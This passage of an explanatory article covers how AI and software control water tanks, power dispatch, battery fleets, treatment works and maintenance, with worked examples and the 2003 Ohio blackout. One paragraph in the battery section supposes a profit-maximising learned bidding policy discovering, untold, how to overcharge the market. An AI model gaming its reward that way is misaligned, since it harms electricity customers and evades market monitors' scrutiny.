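| Schedule | Take the inlet pump out of service on Thursday | The pump's controller and a repair crew | A maintenance planner |
| Permission | Let a contractor's laptop read the level but not change the setpoint | Network equipment and the PLC's login check | An administrator or a fixed list |

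Few plants rely on learned models for everything, or nearly everything, in this table. *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026) describes a PLC as running a largely fixed task once engineers have set it up, with AI mostly helping them choose, program and commission the equipment. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) goes further, proposing that AI agents, some for the whole system and some for single devices, build and revise the control software. Even in that design, a model whose answers vary from run to run does not have to control each physical action.

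A control plane sends its decisions to the devices, so advisory AI, such as the tools in Emerson's *What Is AI‑Assisted Operation in Power Plants?*, doesn't strictly count as one. But Anna Corsaro, a security analyst, warns in HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* that a recommendation tool can gradually become the real decision-maker as operators get used to it. If the tank's operator enters every suggested setpoint for a year without checking, the model in practice determines the level.

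Some companies no longer need an operator to type in the AI's decisions. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert Lee, the industrial-security company's chief executive, reports serious discussions and some early deployments of AI agents that make decisions in battery, solar and wind farms.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A network switch carries out an instruction almost immediately, but a new setpoint starts a physical process that takes time and can go badly. The tank needs half an hour to fall from 60 to 30 percent, and the level may drop below 30 before settling. If a model changed the setpoint every two minutes, the level would never settle. Whoever designs the upper layer therefore has to know how the loops below respond, a concern that people writing software to fill in forwarding tables can mostly ignore.

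The tank's PLC also does more than look up an answer. It corrects for disturbances that the upper layer has no information about, and the separate shut-off works regardless of the setpoint the upper layer sends.

The comparison has another weakness in a power grid, where operators cannot choose a route for electricity the way a network's control plane chooses one for each packet. Power divides among the available lines according to the laws of physics. When one line fails, its load moves to the others at once, without instruction. Operators can influence the flows by changing generation, switching lines or disconnecting customers.

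The time scales don't match either. Haleplidis and colleagues say a network's control plane operates on a time scale of roughly milliseconds. They also describe a management plane, which configures and monitors the devices over minutes, hours or days and has traditionally relied on people. By that measure, a model that revises the tank's setpoint every ten minutes belongs to the management plane.

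Industrial engineers call most of this supervisory control, and the practice is old. According to *Earning The Right To Close The Loop in Industrial AI*, from the newsletter itotinsider, petrochemical engineers in the 1970s calculated setpoints with simulations that took hours on a mainframe. The results were extra information for people, and the technique took almost 30 years to become a closed-loop optimiser that plants trusted.

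When a single model picks the setpoint of a single tank, "control plane" means no more than "supervisory control". The newer term is useful when the same software issues permissions and repair schedules as well as setpoints, since "supervisory control" usually refers only to running the process. It is also useful when one program controls equipment at many sites, perhaps from many manufacturers, as a network controller manages many switches. In both cases, a single fault can affect decisions that used to fail separately.

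### Four failures on one tank

Suppose a learned model sends the tank's PLC a new setpoint every ten minutes. An operator used to choose the setpoint, but the model now does so without approval. The PLC still runs the proportional-integral formula and accepts any setpoint between 20 and 90 percent.

If the link to the model breaks, the PLC keeps the last setpoint, say 60 percent, and goes on correcting the valve. The town loses only the benefit of the model's forecasts, such as a fuller tank before a hot evening. Losing the link would be more serious if the model had replaced the formula and set the valve directly. If the valve stayed at 40 percent while demand rose to require 48, the level would fall by 1.6 points every ten minutes, and a tank at 60 percent would run dry in six and a quarter hours. A basic software-defined network depends more on its link than the tank with its formula does.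 According to Haleplidis and colleagues, when a switch cannot reach its controller, the affected traffic has to wait until the connection returns.

An instruction can also stay in force after the reason for it has passed. Suppose the model lowers a tank's setpoint to 30 percent for Thursday's inspection, and the link breaks at 11 o'clock. The crew leaves at noon, but the order to refill never arrives, so the PLC holds the tank at 30 percent all weekend, with half the usual reserve. The PLC detects no error because the level matches the setpoint. An engineer could program the PLC to return to 60 percent whenever the link fails, but on that Thursday the tank would have started to fill at 11 with the crew still inside. It is hard to find a fallback that is right at every moment, and a designer who knows only that the system "fails safe" doesn't know which fallback it will use.

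A wrong instruction may lie within the permitted range. Suppose that on a hot afternoon the model underestimates the evening's demand and sends a target of 25 percent. The PLC accepts it because it is between 20 and 90. That evening the town uses more water than the inlet can supply, and even with the valve fully open, the level drops by 2 points every ten minutes for three hours. If the tank had started at 60 percent, it would have ended the evening at 24. Because it starts at 25, it is empty after two hours and five minutes. The sensor, valve, formula and range check have all worked correctly, and the shut-off at 95 percent does not protect against the tank running empty.

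Finally, two instructions can conflict. Suppose one program sets the tank level to 80 percent to use cheap night-time electricity, and another sets it to 30 percent for an inspection. The two setpoints arrive alternately, five minutes apart, and the PLC uses the latest one. With a gain of 2, the 50-point difference changes the formula's immediate response by 100 points, the valve's whole range. At a level of 55 percent, the valve would switch between 90 percent open and fully shut every five minutes, and the tank would reach neither target.

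Engineers can install a second copy of the model in case the first stops sending setpoints, but this can make conflicting setpoints more likely. If the link between the two copies breaks, both may send setpoints. Haleplidis and colleagues describe the same trade-off in networks, where having several controllers in different places makes a lost connection less serious, but the controllers may no longer give consistent instructions.

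### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and 61,800 megawatts of demand. No AI was involved; the monitoring software was conventional, and people were responsible for acting on what it displayed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) makes the blackout one of the best-documented examples of a supervisory layer failing while the equipment below it kept running.

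Two organisations were watching the grid in northern Ohio. FirstEnergy, the local utility, ran the lines from its control room. MISO, the regional reliability coordinator, oversaw a wider area with a state estimator, a program that combines measurements with a mathematical model of the grid to estimate the flow on each line. MISO used these estimates to simulate what would happen if another line or generator failed.

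At about 12:15 the state estimator stopped giving a usable answer because it treated an out-of-service line as working. An analyst corrected this by about 13:00, but had switched off the trigger that ran the program every five minutes and forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40. By then a second line had failed, the model had not been updated, and the program again could not reach a solution. It did not return to full automatic operation until 16:04.

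Meanwhile, FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled while processing an event. Its last valid alarm came at 14:14. New data piled up behind the stalled event, and at 14:41 the server running the alarms failed. The system automatically moved the stalled alarm program to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but the alarms were still frozen, and the technicians did not check with the control room.

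The operators did not know any of this had happened. They relied on alarms to notice problems, and the system had no way to warn them that the alarms had failed. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading. When a neighbouring utility called about a line that had briefly tripped, an operator dismissed the information because it did not match FirstEnergy's own screens.

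The rest of the control system mostly kept working, so it still collected accurate measurements and operators could still send commands to the equipment. FirstEnergy lost automatic generation control for two short periods, but the Task Force found no sign that this affected the blackout. For about 50 minutes after the last alarm, the lines carried power much as before and nobody needed to make a new decision.

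Then, between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and tripped. None was carrying more than its emergency rating, and the first was at only 44 percent. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The Task Force concluded that by about 15:46 the only way left to avert the blackout might have been to disconnect at least 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron, and that even this may have been too late. Nobody did this, and at 16:06 another major line failed. The outage then spread across the region faster than people could respond.

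Two of the tank's failures also appear here, though people were missing information rather than a machine missing a setpoint. FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms and assumed nothing was wrong, and the charts and MISO's model showed old conditions as current. Untrimmed trees and poor communication also contributed to the blackout. A learned model that monitors a plant and alerts operators only when it detects something unusual would have the same weakness as those alarms, because an operator could not tell whether the plant was running normally or the model had stopped.

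### One instruction for 110,000 batteries

FirstEnergy's backup server failed because it took over the stalled program that the main server had been running. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which several units that should fail independently fail together because they share a cause. A control plane that steers a fleet of machines creates such a shared cause, even if each machine is sound.

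On 9 September 2026, during a heat wave, the solar company Sunrun and the battery maker Tesla discharged more than 140,000 home batteries in California to the grid over three hours in the evening. Sunrun (2026) puts the combined output at 580 megawatts, including 517 from 110,000 Tesla Powerwalls. On 6 October they reached 745 megawatts, which Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Powerwalls supply most of record 745 MW California grid dispatch*, notes is more than most of the state's gas-fired peaking plants can produce. These output figures come from the companies that run the batteries. After an earlier event in July 2025, the consultancy Brattle found a visible reduction in the statewide demand left for other power plants, according to Sunrun (2025).

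In October, one state programme called on the batteries under a written rule because the day-ahead electricity price had passed $200 per megawatt-hour (Sunrun, 2026). Other discharges followed human requests from utilities. The announcements do not describe a learned model deciding when to discharge, but the fleet shows how much equipment such a model would control if a company let it decide.

In September, 110,000 Powerwalls supplied 517 megawatts, an average of about 4.7 kilowatts each. The table compares a fault in one battery with a fault in an instruction sent to all of them.

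| Fault | Batteries affected | Change in supply |
|---|---|---|
| One battery ignores the order to discharge | 1 | 0.0047 MW |
| One battery in every hundred fails, each for its own reason | 1,100 | 5.2 MW |
| The order never reaches the fleet | 110,000 | 517 MW |
| The fleet receives an order to charge, at the same rate | 110,000 | 1,034 MW |

The last figure is twice the one above it, because the grid loses 517 megawatts of supply and gains 517 megawatts of demand. These are upper limits for a single error. Sunrun owns and operates 55 percent of the Powerwalls, so a mistake confined to its share would remove about 284 megawatts of supply.

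Common-mode failure also changes what a grid operator has to prepare for. Suppose each battery independently has a 1 percent chance of failing on a given evening. The expected loss is 5.2 megawatts, and with so many batteries the actual loss will almost always be between 4.7 and 5.7. Now suppose the batteries never fail, but the shared instruction has a 1 percent chance of not going out. The expected loss is still 5.2 megawatts, but the operator loses nothing on most evenings and all 517 megawatts on one evening in a hundred, on average. An average reliability figure for the fleet would be the same in both cases.

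Grids can cope with sudden losses of this size, because large power stations also fail. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, a 597-megawatt generator near Cleveland tripped at 13:31, and the remaining lines stayed well within their normal ratings. The loss of the generator mattered later, when the lines began to fail. But operators call on a fleet of batteries mainly on hot evenings when supply is already tight, so a faulty instruction would probably come at a bad time.

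A fleet of plants can fail together even without a central computer. Suppose 200 towns each run a copy of the same learned valve policy on their own equipment, with no connection between them. A heat wave pushes demand beyond anything in the training simulations, and none of the 200 policies opens its valve past 65 percent. Copies of a written formula can also share a mistake, but the mistake is easier to find in a formula.

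Giving each site its own model reduces this risk but does not remove every shared cause. TwinThread, an industrial software company, has more than two million AI models in production on its platform, according to IIoT World (2026). The company says some customers have gone five years without changing setpoints by hand, letting the software adjust them for product quality. Two million models are unlikely to all have the same blind spot, but a platform outage or bad update could still affect many of them at once.

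Such shared connections are already common in electricity. Virtual power plants group many small devices so that they can act like one large plant. North America has 47.2 gigawatts of flexible capacity in them, according to T&D World's *Virtual Power Plant Capacity Increases 25.9% Year-Over-Year to 47.2 GW* (2026). Many separate companies run these plants, so no single instruction reaches all of that capacity.

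Control of rooftop solar may be more concentrated. Its inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, often connect to a manufacturer's cloud service. According to Energy Global's *New report*, a risk assessment by the consultancy DNV for the trade association SolarPower Europe found that an attacker who gained control of 3 gigawatts of generation could seriously affect Europe's grid, and that more than a dozen manufacturers each control significantly more than that. Three gigawatts is nearly six times what the Powerwalls supplied in September. The assessment covers attacks, not AI, but a faulty command or update could reach the same inverters without an attacker.

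## How does AI decide which generators, batteries and pumps run?

On most large grids, including PJM, software calculated the dispatch long before anyone added a learned model. Learned models mostly forecast the demand that goes into this calculation, approximate its result, or help the people who prepare and check it. Some battery owners let software make offers to the electricity market without a trader. In a waterworks, a learned model is more likely to take over a decision an operator used to make, such as how much of a chemical to add.

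### Three generators and a weak line

Economic dispatch means finding the cheapest set of outputs that meets demand without overloading anything. Written out, the problem is:

minimise Σ c_i p_i

subject to Σ p_i = D, 0 ≤ p_i ≤ P_i for every unit i, and |f_k| ≤ F_k for every line k

Here p_i is the output of unit i, c_i is its cost per megawatt-hour, P_i is its maximum output, and D is the demand. The flow on line k is f_k, which follows from the outputs and the location of the demand, and F_k is the most that line can carry.

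For example, a town might need 180 megawatts and have three units of 100 megawatts each. Unit A costs $20 per megawatt-hour, B costs $40 and C costs $90. The cheapest option is to use all 100 megawatts from A first, then 80 from B and none from C. This costs 100 × 20 + 80 × 40 = $5,200 an hour.

If a weak line limits A to 70 megawatts, B goes up to 100, C has to supply the last 10, and the cost rises to 1,400 + 4,000 + 900 = $6,300 an hour. One more megawatt from A would replace a megawatt from C and save $70 an hour. An optimiser reports this figure for every limit it reaches, so engineers can see which lines cost the most.

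Real units can also have a minimum output. If C could not run below 40 megawatts, B would have to fall to 70 to make room for it, and the hour would cost $7,800. Deciding which units to start is called unit commitment, and it is much harder than setting the output of units that are already running. Three units have eight on-off combinations. ERCOT manages about 1,250 units, and the number of their combinations has 377 digits. Solvers rule out nearly all of these without trying them. The dispatch usually also has to keep lines within their limits if any single line or generator fails, which adds another set of limits for each possible failure.

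### Forecasts

The optimiser takes the demand forecast as given, so a bad forecast produces a bad dispatch even when the arithmetic is correct. With the weak line in place, a forecast of 165 megawatts leads to 70 from A, 95 from B and nothing from C. If the town then uses 180, A and B can supply only 170 of it, and C may need an hour to start. A forecast of 160 to 185 megawatts would have given the operators a reason to start C early. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Great Britain's grid, wants its future control-room software to provide this kind of forecast.

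Forecasters used to estimate demand, wind and sunshine with statistical formulas and their own corrections. Learned models now do part of that work. Like the tank's demand forecast, these forecasts are advisory only if a person decides whether the equipment acts on them.

Batteries have created a new forecasting problem, because an empty battery cannot deliver the power its owner has offered. ERCOT has built a tool that predicts how much charge the batteries on its grid will hold, individually and in total. It updates hourly and looks ahead two hours, a day and a week. It averages predictions from seven learned models and uses a separate neural network for some kinds of extreme weather. A companion tool forecasts large flexible loads. Both tools are advisory and are used by ERCOT's staff.

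In Great Britain, wind forecasts beat their benchmark in the year to March 2026 but demand forecasts missed theirs, according to NESO's *Incentives BP3 End-Scheme Report* (2026). New features in the wind model improved its monthly accuracy score by 5 to 10 percent. NESO says demand forecasts fell short because its forecasters had been concentrating on a new set of AI models, which were late. It has also delivered a new real-time demand predictor for the control room. It reports a significant early improvement over the old one but gives no figure.

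NESO estimates on its *Volta* project page that the predictor could save about £43 million if it cuts the error by 50 megawatts, at an average cost of £100 per megawatt-hour. This appears to be 50 × £100 × 8,760 hours, or £43.8 million a year. The figure assumes that the improvement holds in every hour of the year, and is not a measured saving. Balancing the British grid cost £3,093 million in 2025–26, so the full amount would be about 1.4 percent of the bill.

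### Learned shortcuts

A full optimisation takes time, but a neural network can learn to imitate it. Engineers run the ordinary solver on many thousands of cases and train the network to predict the solver's answers from the inputs. After that, a new case needs only a quick pass through the network. Replacing the solver with the network takes away a person's say in the decision only if the new process skips an approval step that the old one had.

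The difficulty shows up in the three-unit example. The network has to reproduce the second row of this table, and it comes very close:

| Dispatch | A | B | C | Cost per hour | Allowed with the weak line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best answer without the limit | 100 | 80 | 0 | $5,200 | No, 30 MW too much from A |
| Best answer with the limit | 70 | 100 | 10 | $6,300 | Yes |
| Learned shortcut | 72 | 100 | 8 | $6,160 | No, 2 MW too much from A |
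| Learned shortcut with A cut to 70 | 70 | 100 | 8 | $6,120 | No, 2 MW short of demand |

The shortcut's answer is within 2 megawatts of the best one for every unit and within about 2 percent on cost. It costs less than $6,300, the lowest cost of any permitted dispatch, so it must break a rule. Exceeding the limit by 2 megawatts would probably not damage the line that evening, but limits often include a margin for the next failure, and the shortcut has used up some of that margin.

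Cutting A back to 70 leaves the town 2 megawatts short, so C has to make up the difference. This is easy with three units, but on a real grid the extra output from C might overload another line, and fixing that overload might cause a third. Correcting the neural network's answer can then turn into the same optimisation the neural network was supposed to replace.

Better average accuracy doesn't solve this, because the cheapest dispatch usually sits exactly on one or more limits. The optimiser uses cheap power until it reaches them. If the network's outputs fall above and below 70 megawatts equally often when the line is full, it breaks the limit in half of those cases, even if its errors shrink to a tenth of their size. Engineers can train it to aim lower, say for 68 megawatts, but then C has to produce 12 megawatts and the hour costs $140 more than it should.

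A safer design has the network predict which limits will matter and leaves the arithmetic to conventional software. If the network predicts that the weak line and unit B will both reach their limits, the software calculates C's share as 180 − 70 − 100 = 10 megawatts. If the network overlooks the weak line, the software assigns 100 megawatts to A, checks this against the line's limit of 70, rejects it and runs the full solver. A wrong prediction then wastes time without endangering the line, as long as the check covers every limit.

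Fast approximations can also screen many possible future scenarios. ERCOT has to restrict its real-time studies because the full calculation with security limits is so slow. In an August 2025 review, it suggested machine learning as a possible remedy but had not adopted it for this purpose at the time. Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory told a US government summit in July 2026 that grid operators examine only a handful of the scenarios they might face. POWER Magazine reports his claim that "grid foundation models", trained on voltages, power and frequency instead of text, run up to a thousand times faster than existing methods. His main example was studies for connecting new data centres, which are part of planning rather than dispatch.

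At that speed, a model could screen a thousand scenarios in the time the exact solver takes to solve one. The article gives no figure for how often the model misses an overload, which an engineer would want to know because a dangerous scenario passed as harmless never reaches the exact solver. A false alarm causes one unnecessary run of that solver.

### Switching lines

Switching off unit A's weak line is sometimes a cheaper way to deal with it. Suppose A's power reaches the town over two lines and divides equally between them. One can carry 100 megawatts and the other only 35. When A produces 70 megawatts, the weak line is full while the strong one has 65 megawatts to spare. If an operator disconnects the weak line, all of A's power takes the strong one, A can run at 100 megawatts, and the cost drops from $6,300 to $5,200 an hour. But a single fault on the remaining line would then cut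 A off.

Operators know some of these moves from experience and advance studies, but they can't try them all. Twenty lines that can each be open or closed give more than a million combinations, and substations can also be rearranged internally. Reinforcement learning, already used on distillation columns, is a natural way to search for good moves by trial and error in a simulator.

RTE, which runs France's transmission grid, tested this idea in a series of contests called Learning to Run a Power Network, beginning in 2019. Each entrant's program controlled a simulated grid in five-minute steps. It could reconnect lines and rearrange substations and, in later contests, change generators' outputs. The program lost if the grid collapsed. One contest in 2020 added an opponent that attacked lines. A team from the South Korean university KAIST won another contest that year with a program that acted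 only when a line neared its limit and evaluated each move by the grid arrangement it would produce.

The 2022 winner, from the Austrian company enliteAI, combined a learned policy with a search through future moves, like the programs that play chess and Go. Its developers reported that it cut the average amount of redispatching, meaning costly changes to generators' planned output, by 60 percent, also in simulation. The contest programs acted without approval, but they controlled only a simulated grid, and a simulator leaves out much that matters to an operator, such as a breaker that sticks or a crew working on the line. A 2021 contest was closer to control-room practice because the program had to raise an alarm ahead of trouble it might not be able to handle, so that a person would have time to take over.

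Plans for real grids are more modest. Siemens Energy is developing a switching tool with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and the Orlando Utilities Commission. According to POWER Magazine, the tool generates safe switching options and ranks them by risk, technical limits and the operators' preferences, and an operator reviews the recommendation before anyone acts on it. The first phase is to produce a prototype and compare it with traditional power-flow methods, so there are no results from live operation yet.

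### Batteries and the price of waiting

A battery can sell its energy only once before recharging, so its owner has to decide when to sell. For example, a 10-megawatt battery connected near the town might hold an hour's charge. In the hour when C supplies the last 10 megawatts at $90, the battery could take C's place by offering its energy at $85, which would cut the total cost from $6,300 to $6,250. But if the owner expects a price of $150 in the next hour, waiting makes more sense.

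Many large batteries now use bidding software to make decisions that traders used to make. The software forecasts prices, works out the best times to charge and discharge, and submits offers without waiting for approval. Tesla's Autobidder, which the Hornsdale battery in South Australia has used, is one example. The grid operator still uses its own written optimisation to decide whether to accept each offer.

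Unlike a learned forecast, a learned bidder can also increase its reward by overcharging. In the case without the weak line, B supplies 80 megawatts and its $40 offer sets the price for everybody. If B's owner asks for $89 instead, B is still cheaper than C, so the optimiser takes the same 80 megawatts and B earns $7,120 an hour instead of $3,200. A bidding policy that learns by trial and error to maximise profit could find this strategy without being told to overcharge. Human traders can find it too, but market monitors, who look out for it, can ask a trader what the price was based on.

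The British industry calls it a "skip" when the control room passes over a cheaper offer for a more expensive one, such as calling on C at $90 when the battery was available at $85. ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) reports that the skip rate for batteries fell from 49 percent in the first half of 2025 to 38 percent in the first half of 2026. Some skips are unavoidable, for instance when a power line is full and the cheaper unit's electricity can't get to where it is needed.

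This improvement is one of the clearest published in dispatch from these two years, and it seems to have come from conventional software, new rules and extra staffing, with little contribution from AI. Batteries began sending NESO better information about their availability in November 2025. The control room got better tools, including one for instructing many units at once, and an additional engineer to help dispatch small units and batteries. NESO's figure for all technologies fell from 42 percent in April 2025 to 30 percent in March 2026, and neither account credits a learned model.

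Software can also dispatch demand. T&D World's *UK Trial Demonstrates Data Centers Can Adjust Electricity Demand Using AI Technology* (2026) describes a test in which a program called Emerald Conductor directly controlled the power use of 96 AI chips in London. Over more than 200 simulated grid events, it cut their demand by up to 40 percent without interrupting the most important computing jobs, and in one case by about 30 percent within 30 seconds. The figures come from National Grid and its partners, though, and the article does not explain how much of the program's response was learned and how much followed written rules.

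### Great Britain's control room

In Britain, generators mostly decide for themselves when to run (Woodhouse, 2026, *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing*), whereas PJM and ERCOT dispatch them centrally. NESO then pays some of Britain's generators to produce more or less so that supply matches demand. Its control-room engineers issue these instructions with advice from an algorithm. By May 2026, NESO had a new optimiser, also advisory, ready to run in parallel with the old one. Modo Energy's *NESO Roadmap 2026* describes a further step, planned from April 2026, in which engineers set the limits for a congested part of the grid and the optimiser works within them.

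NESO's AI programme for the control room, Volta, is intended to "aid real-time decision-making" (*Digitalisation Strategy and Action Plan*, 2026). In the planned design, learned models predict demand, generation and flows through cables to other countries. Optimisers then calculate a dispatch for a series of future times, and operators see the result on a display. A feasibility study for Volta suggested keeping the model of the transmission network and the system's requirements rule-based. In the three-unit example, a learned model would predict the 180 megawatts of demand, while the 70-megawatt limit would stay a written number that an engineer can look up.

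Engineers still schedule generating units largely by hand, from a day ahead to four hours ahead, in a 47-step process that draws on several data sources and a lot of experience. The registration document for NESO's *Volta* (2025) includes £1 million for one project to help with this, an "Advanced Scheduling Adviser", which the company Faculty AI would help to build. The adviser is supposed to recommend units for the key points in the next 4 to 24 hours and explain each choice, and engineers could change its settings and ask again. According to the *Volta* project page, NESO hopes the adviser will also include batteries, which the control room has not traditionally considered when scheduling.

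The adviser was a proof of concept on historical data. NESO wrote at the start that it had no clear method yet for estimating the financial benefit, and that the technology might not be feasible. Another Volta project, the Grand Optimiser, is a partnership with Tapestry, part of Alphabet's research lab X. NESO's *The Volta programme* lists the project's products as an overall design, a system architecture, a roadmap and a mock-up of the screens. NESO says a completed comparison with grid operators abroad produced 20 recommendations and a plan for dispatch software up to 2028. Apart from the forecasting tools, then, Volta had mostly delivered studies and prototypes by mid-2026.

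### Language models in American control rooms

California ISO, which runs most of California's grid, has brought a language model further into daily work, but for outages rather than dispatch. Owners file a request to take a power station or line out of service for repair. Staff check the request because an error would feed into the market software and reliability studies. MISO's monitoring program had this kind of error in August 2003, when it treated an out-of-service line as working.

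*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes the pilot, which uses a tool called Genie from the software company OATI. Genie looks up past requests and operating procedures, flags anything unusual in a new request and suggests the next step. Operators make the final decision. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports that the system was in production by 2026. In the area of the western United States where California ISO coordinates reliability, owners file more than 500 generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, and reviewing a day's outages takes about 40 hours of staff time. Each night, the software analyses more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes. These figures come from OATI, where Khuhro is a senior vice president, and its customer.

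People still review the requests in the morning after the software produces its report, so the 40 hours of work has not shrunk to eight minutes. Khuhro does not give the staff hours after the change, or how often Genie misses a faulty request or flags a good one. The model now screens each request first, which can influence the decision a lot if reviewers spend less time on requests without a flag.

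ERCOT is working on a similar problem in its market, where most price anomalies come from wrong data going into the dispatch software. Some have escaped its rule-based checks for more than six months, and in 2025 it was developing a learned tool to find such errors faster. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is also working with MIT on machine learning for connecting new projects to the grid, which again is planning rather than dispatch.

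US national laboratories have been trying out assistants that deal with the state of the grid more directly. *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model that reads procedures, suggests actions and tries them on a simulated copy of the grid before advising the operator. It cannot carry out its own suggestions. The case study was much narrower: the model had to match up the different names that control rooms and planning departments often use for the same equipment. A simulation of one grid event with the matched data closely followed the control room's own version. This was useful clerical work, but it did not test the model's advice on running a grid.

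By June 2026 the eGridGPT project had an alarm dashboard that runs on a utility's own computers. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes the dashboard and lists obstacles, including the shortage of training data that utilities can share and extreme events missing from a model's training data. GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, uses a language model to interpret an engineer's question but leaves the calculations, a weakness of language models, to a conventional solver that computes the flows. Its developers got correct solutions on standard test grids with every language model they tried, but those grids are far smaller and tidier than a real one. AZoM reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory began a project with Amazon in 2026 to test decision-support tools in the laboratory's operations centre. The announcement gives no results.

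Lucy Yu, the British government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, consulted widely in the industry for an independent review. Her *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026) finds that AI is already used for forecasting, maintenance and planning, but calls autonomous grid functions "neither mature nor commonplace anywhere in the world". It also finds that promising applications often remain trials, partly because one company bears the cost and risk while the benefits spread across the whole system. These findings fit the British and American cases, where learned models have made the most progress in forecasting and paperwork.

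### Pumps, chemicals and air

Water is easier to store than electricity, so a water company has more freedom over when to run its pumps. In a simple example, one pump fills a reservoir on a hill. The pump uses 200 kilowatts and raises the level by 8 percentage points an hour. The town draws 8 points overnight, 36 during the day and 20 in the four hours of the evening peak, so the pump has to run for 8 hours a day. An hour of pumping costs $12 at night, $24 during the day and $60 in the evening.

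| Plan | Night | Day | Evening | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump follows demand | 1 h | 4.5 h | 2.5 h | $270 |
| Cheapest plan, level between 20 and 90 percent | 8 h | 0 | 0 | $96 |
| Cheapest plan, level between 40 and 90 percent | 7.25 h | 0.75 h | 0 | $105 |

In the second plan, the reservoir starts the night at 30 percent, reaches 86 percent by morning and is back at 30 percent by the end of the evening. In the third plan, it never drops below 40 percent, which leaves more water for a fire or a burst main but costs an extra $9 a day. An optimiser set only to minimise cost will not keep that reserve unless somebody writes it into the limits, because holding the extra water adds to the cost.

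None of this required learning. A time switch that runs the pump at night would achieve the full saving in the second row. If a learned model saves 64 percent compared with the first row, most of that saving comes from using cheap electricity at night. Learning helps more when demand or prices change from day to day. If a hot day will take an extra 15 points, the pump needs to run for almost two more hours. With a good forecast, it can run those hours during the day for $45. Otherwise, the operators may not notice until the evening, when the same pumping costs $112.50.

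Scheduling a water network with dozens of pumps and reservoirs is a much bigger problem, because each pump changes the pressure that the others work against. Engineers can train a neural network to approximate the slow hydraulic simulation, or train a policy that chooses the pumps directly. As on the grid, a plan based on the approximation can be nearly the cheapest and still take a reservoir slightly below its minimum level. With either method, the utility can choose whether the software only recommends a plan or also runs the pumps. A pumping plan covers many hours, so an operator loses very little by spending ten minutes checking it.

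Chemical dosing leaves less room for this. Waterworks add a coagulant, often an aluminium or iron salt, which makes fine dirt clump together and settle. Too little leaves the water cloudy, while too much wastes chemicals and can make the treatment less effective. Conventional control already adjusts the feed to the flow. At a dose of 20 milligrams per litre and a flow of 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the pump delivers 20 kilograms an hour, and if the flow doubles, so does the feed. But operators have to choose the dose per litre, which they do from experience and from jar tests, in which they stir samples with different doses and see which one clears best.

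This is the choice a learned model can take over, by predicting the right dose from the cloudiness, temperature and acidity of the incoming water. Ordinary feedback is weak here because water can take hours to pass through the settling tanks, so by the time a sensor at the far end detects a bad dose, the plant has been treating water badly for hours. A model can adjust the dose as soon as a storm muddies the river. But because of the same delay, a wrong prediction can go unnoticed for a long time, so a closed-loop dosing model needs written upper and lower limits on the dose.

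The best-known full-scale example is K-water's treatment works at Hwaseong in South Korea, where the state-owned water company uses machine-learning models to set chemical doses and run other stages of treatment under staff supervision. K-water describes the operation as autonomous, meaning that the AI controls the process rather than only advising staff. The World Economic Forum added the works to its list of leading industrial sites in 2024. Comparing chemical use between years can give a misleading estimate of savings, because a cleaner river needs less treatment whether the model or an operator sets the dose. Alternating control between the model and the operators every few days would give a fairer test.

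Sewage treatment plants use bacteria to break down waste. The bacteria need oxygen, and the blowers that supply it often use around half of a plant's electricity. A conventional controller holds the dissolved oxygen at a setpoint, commonly about 2 milligrams per litre. Many plants adjust that setpoint by a written rule when ammonia, one of the main pollutants, rises or falls. A learned controller can choose the setpoint from a forecast of the incoming load and leave the existing loop to run the blowers.

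Lowering the oxygen setpoint can save air because oxygen dissolves faster when the water contains less of it. The rate is roughly proportional to the airflow multiplied by the gap between the actual oxygen level and the maximum the water can hold, about 9 milligrams per litre at ordinary temperatures. Lowering the setpoint from 2 to 1.5 widens the gap from 7 to 7.5, so the same amount of oxygen needs about 7 percent less air. If the setpoint goes too low, the bacteria slow down and ammonia can exceed the limit in the plant's discharge permit. That limit is a constraint like the 70 megawatts on the weak line, but operators may not find out for several hours that the plant has exceeded it.

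## How does a failure prediction become a maintenance decision?

Every dispatch or pumping plan depends on its machines working. Plants adopt predictive maintenance to keep them working while avoiding the drawbacks of older approaches. According to *SurvCF(t)* (2026), a paper on explaining failure forecasts, waiting for a breakdown is often unacceptable where safety is at stake, while servicing at fixed intervals wastes parts that are still usable. Stopping a machine in response to a worrying measurement involves several separate decisions, and a plant can automate some of them and leave the others to people.

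### From a vibration reading to a stopped pump

Suppose the tank's inlet pump normally vibrates at 2.0 millimetres per second, with a standard deviation (the typical size of its variation) of 0.2. Today it vibrates at 2.8. A simple anomaly score divides the difference by the standard deviation, which gives (2.8 − 2.0)/0.2 = 4. A healthy pump would rarely score that high. A learned model can combine many readings, such as vibration, bearing temperature and motor current, and can learn that 2.8 is normal when the pump runs at full speed. A high score is a sign that something is unusual, but it doesn't identify the fault or how soon it will matter.

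Remaining useful life (RUL) is how much longer a machine can run before it fails or needs maintenance. If a pump's vibration is now 2.8 millimetres per second, engineers allow up to 4.5, and the vibration rises by 0.1 a week, the RUL is (4.5 − 2.8)/0.1 = 17 weeks. If the true rise is 0.2 a week, the RUL is eight and a half weeks. Wear often speeds up towards the end, so a straight-line estimate can be far too long. Learned models instead estimate the shape of the decline from the histories of similar machines.

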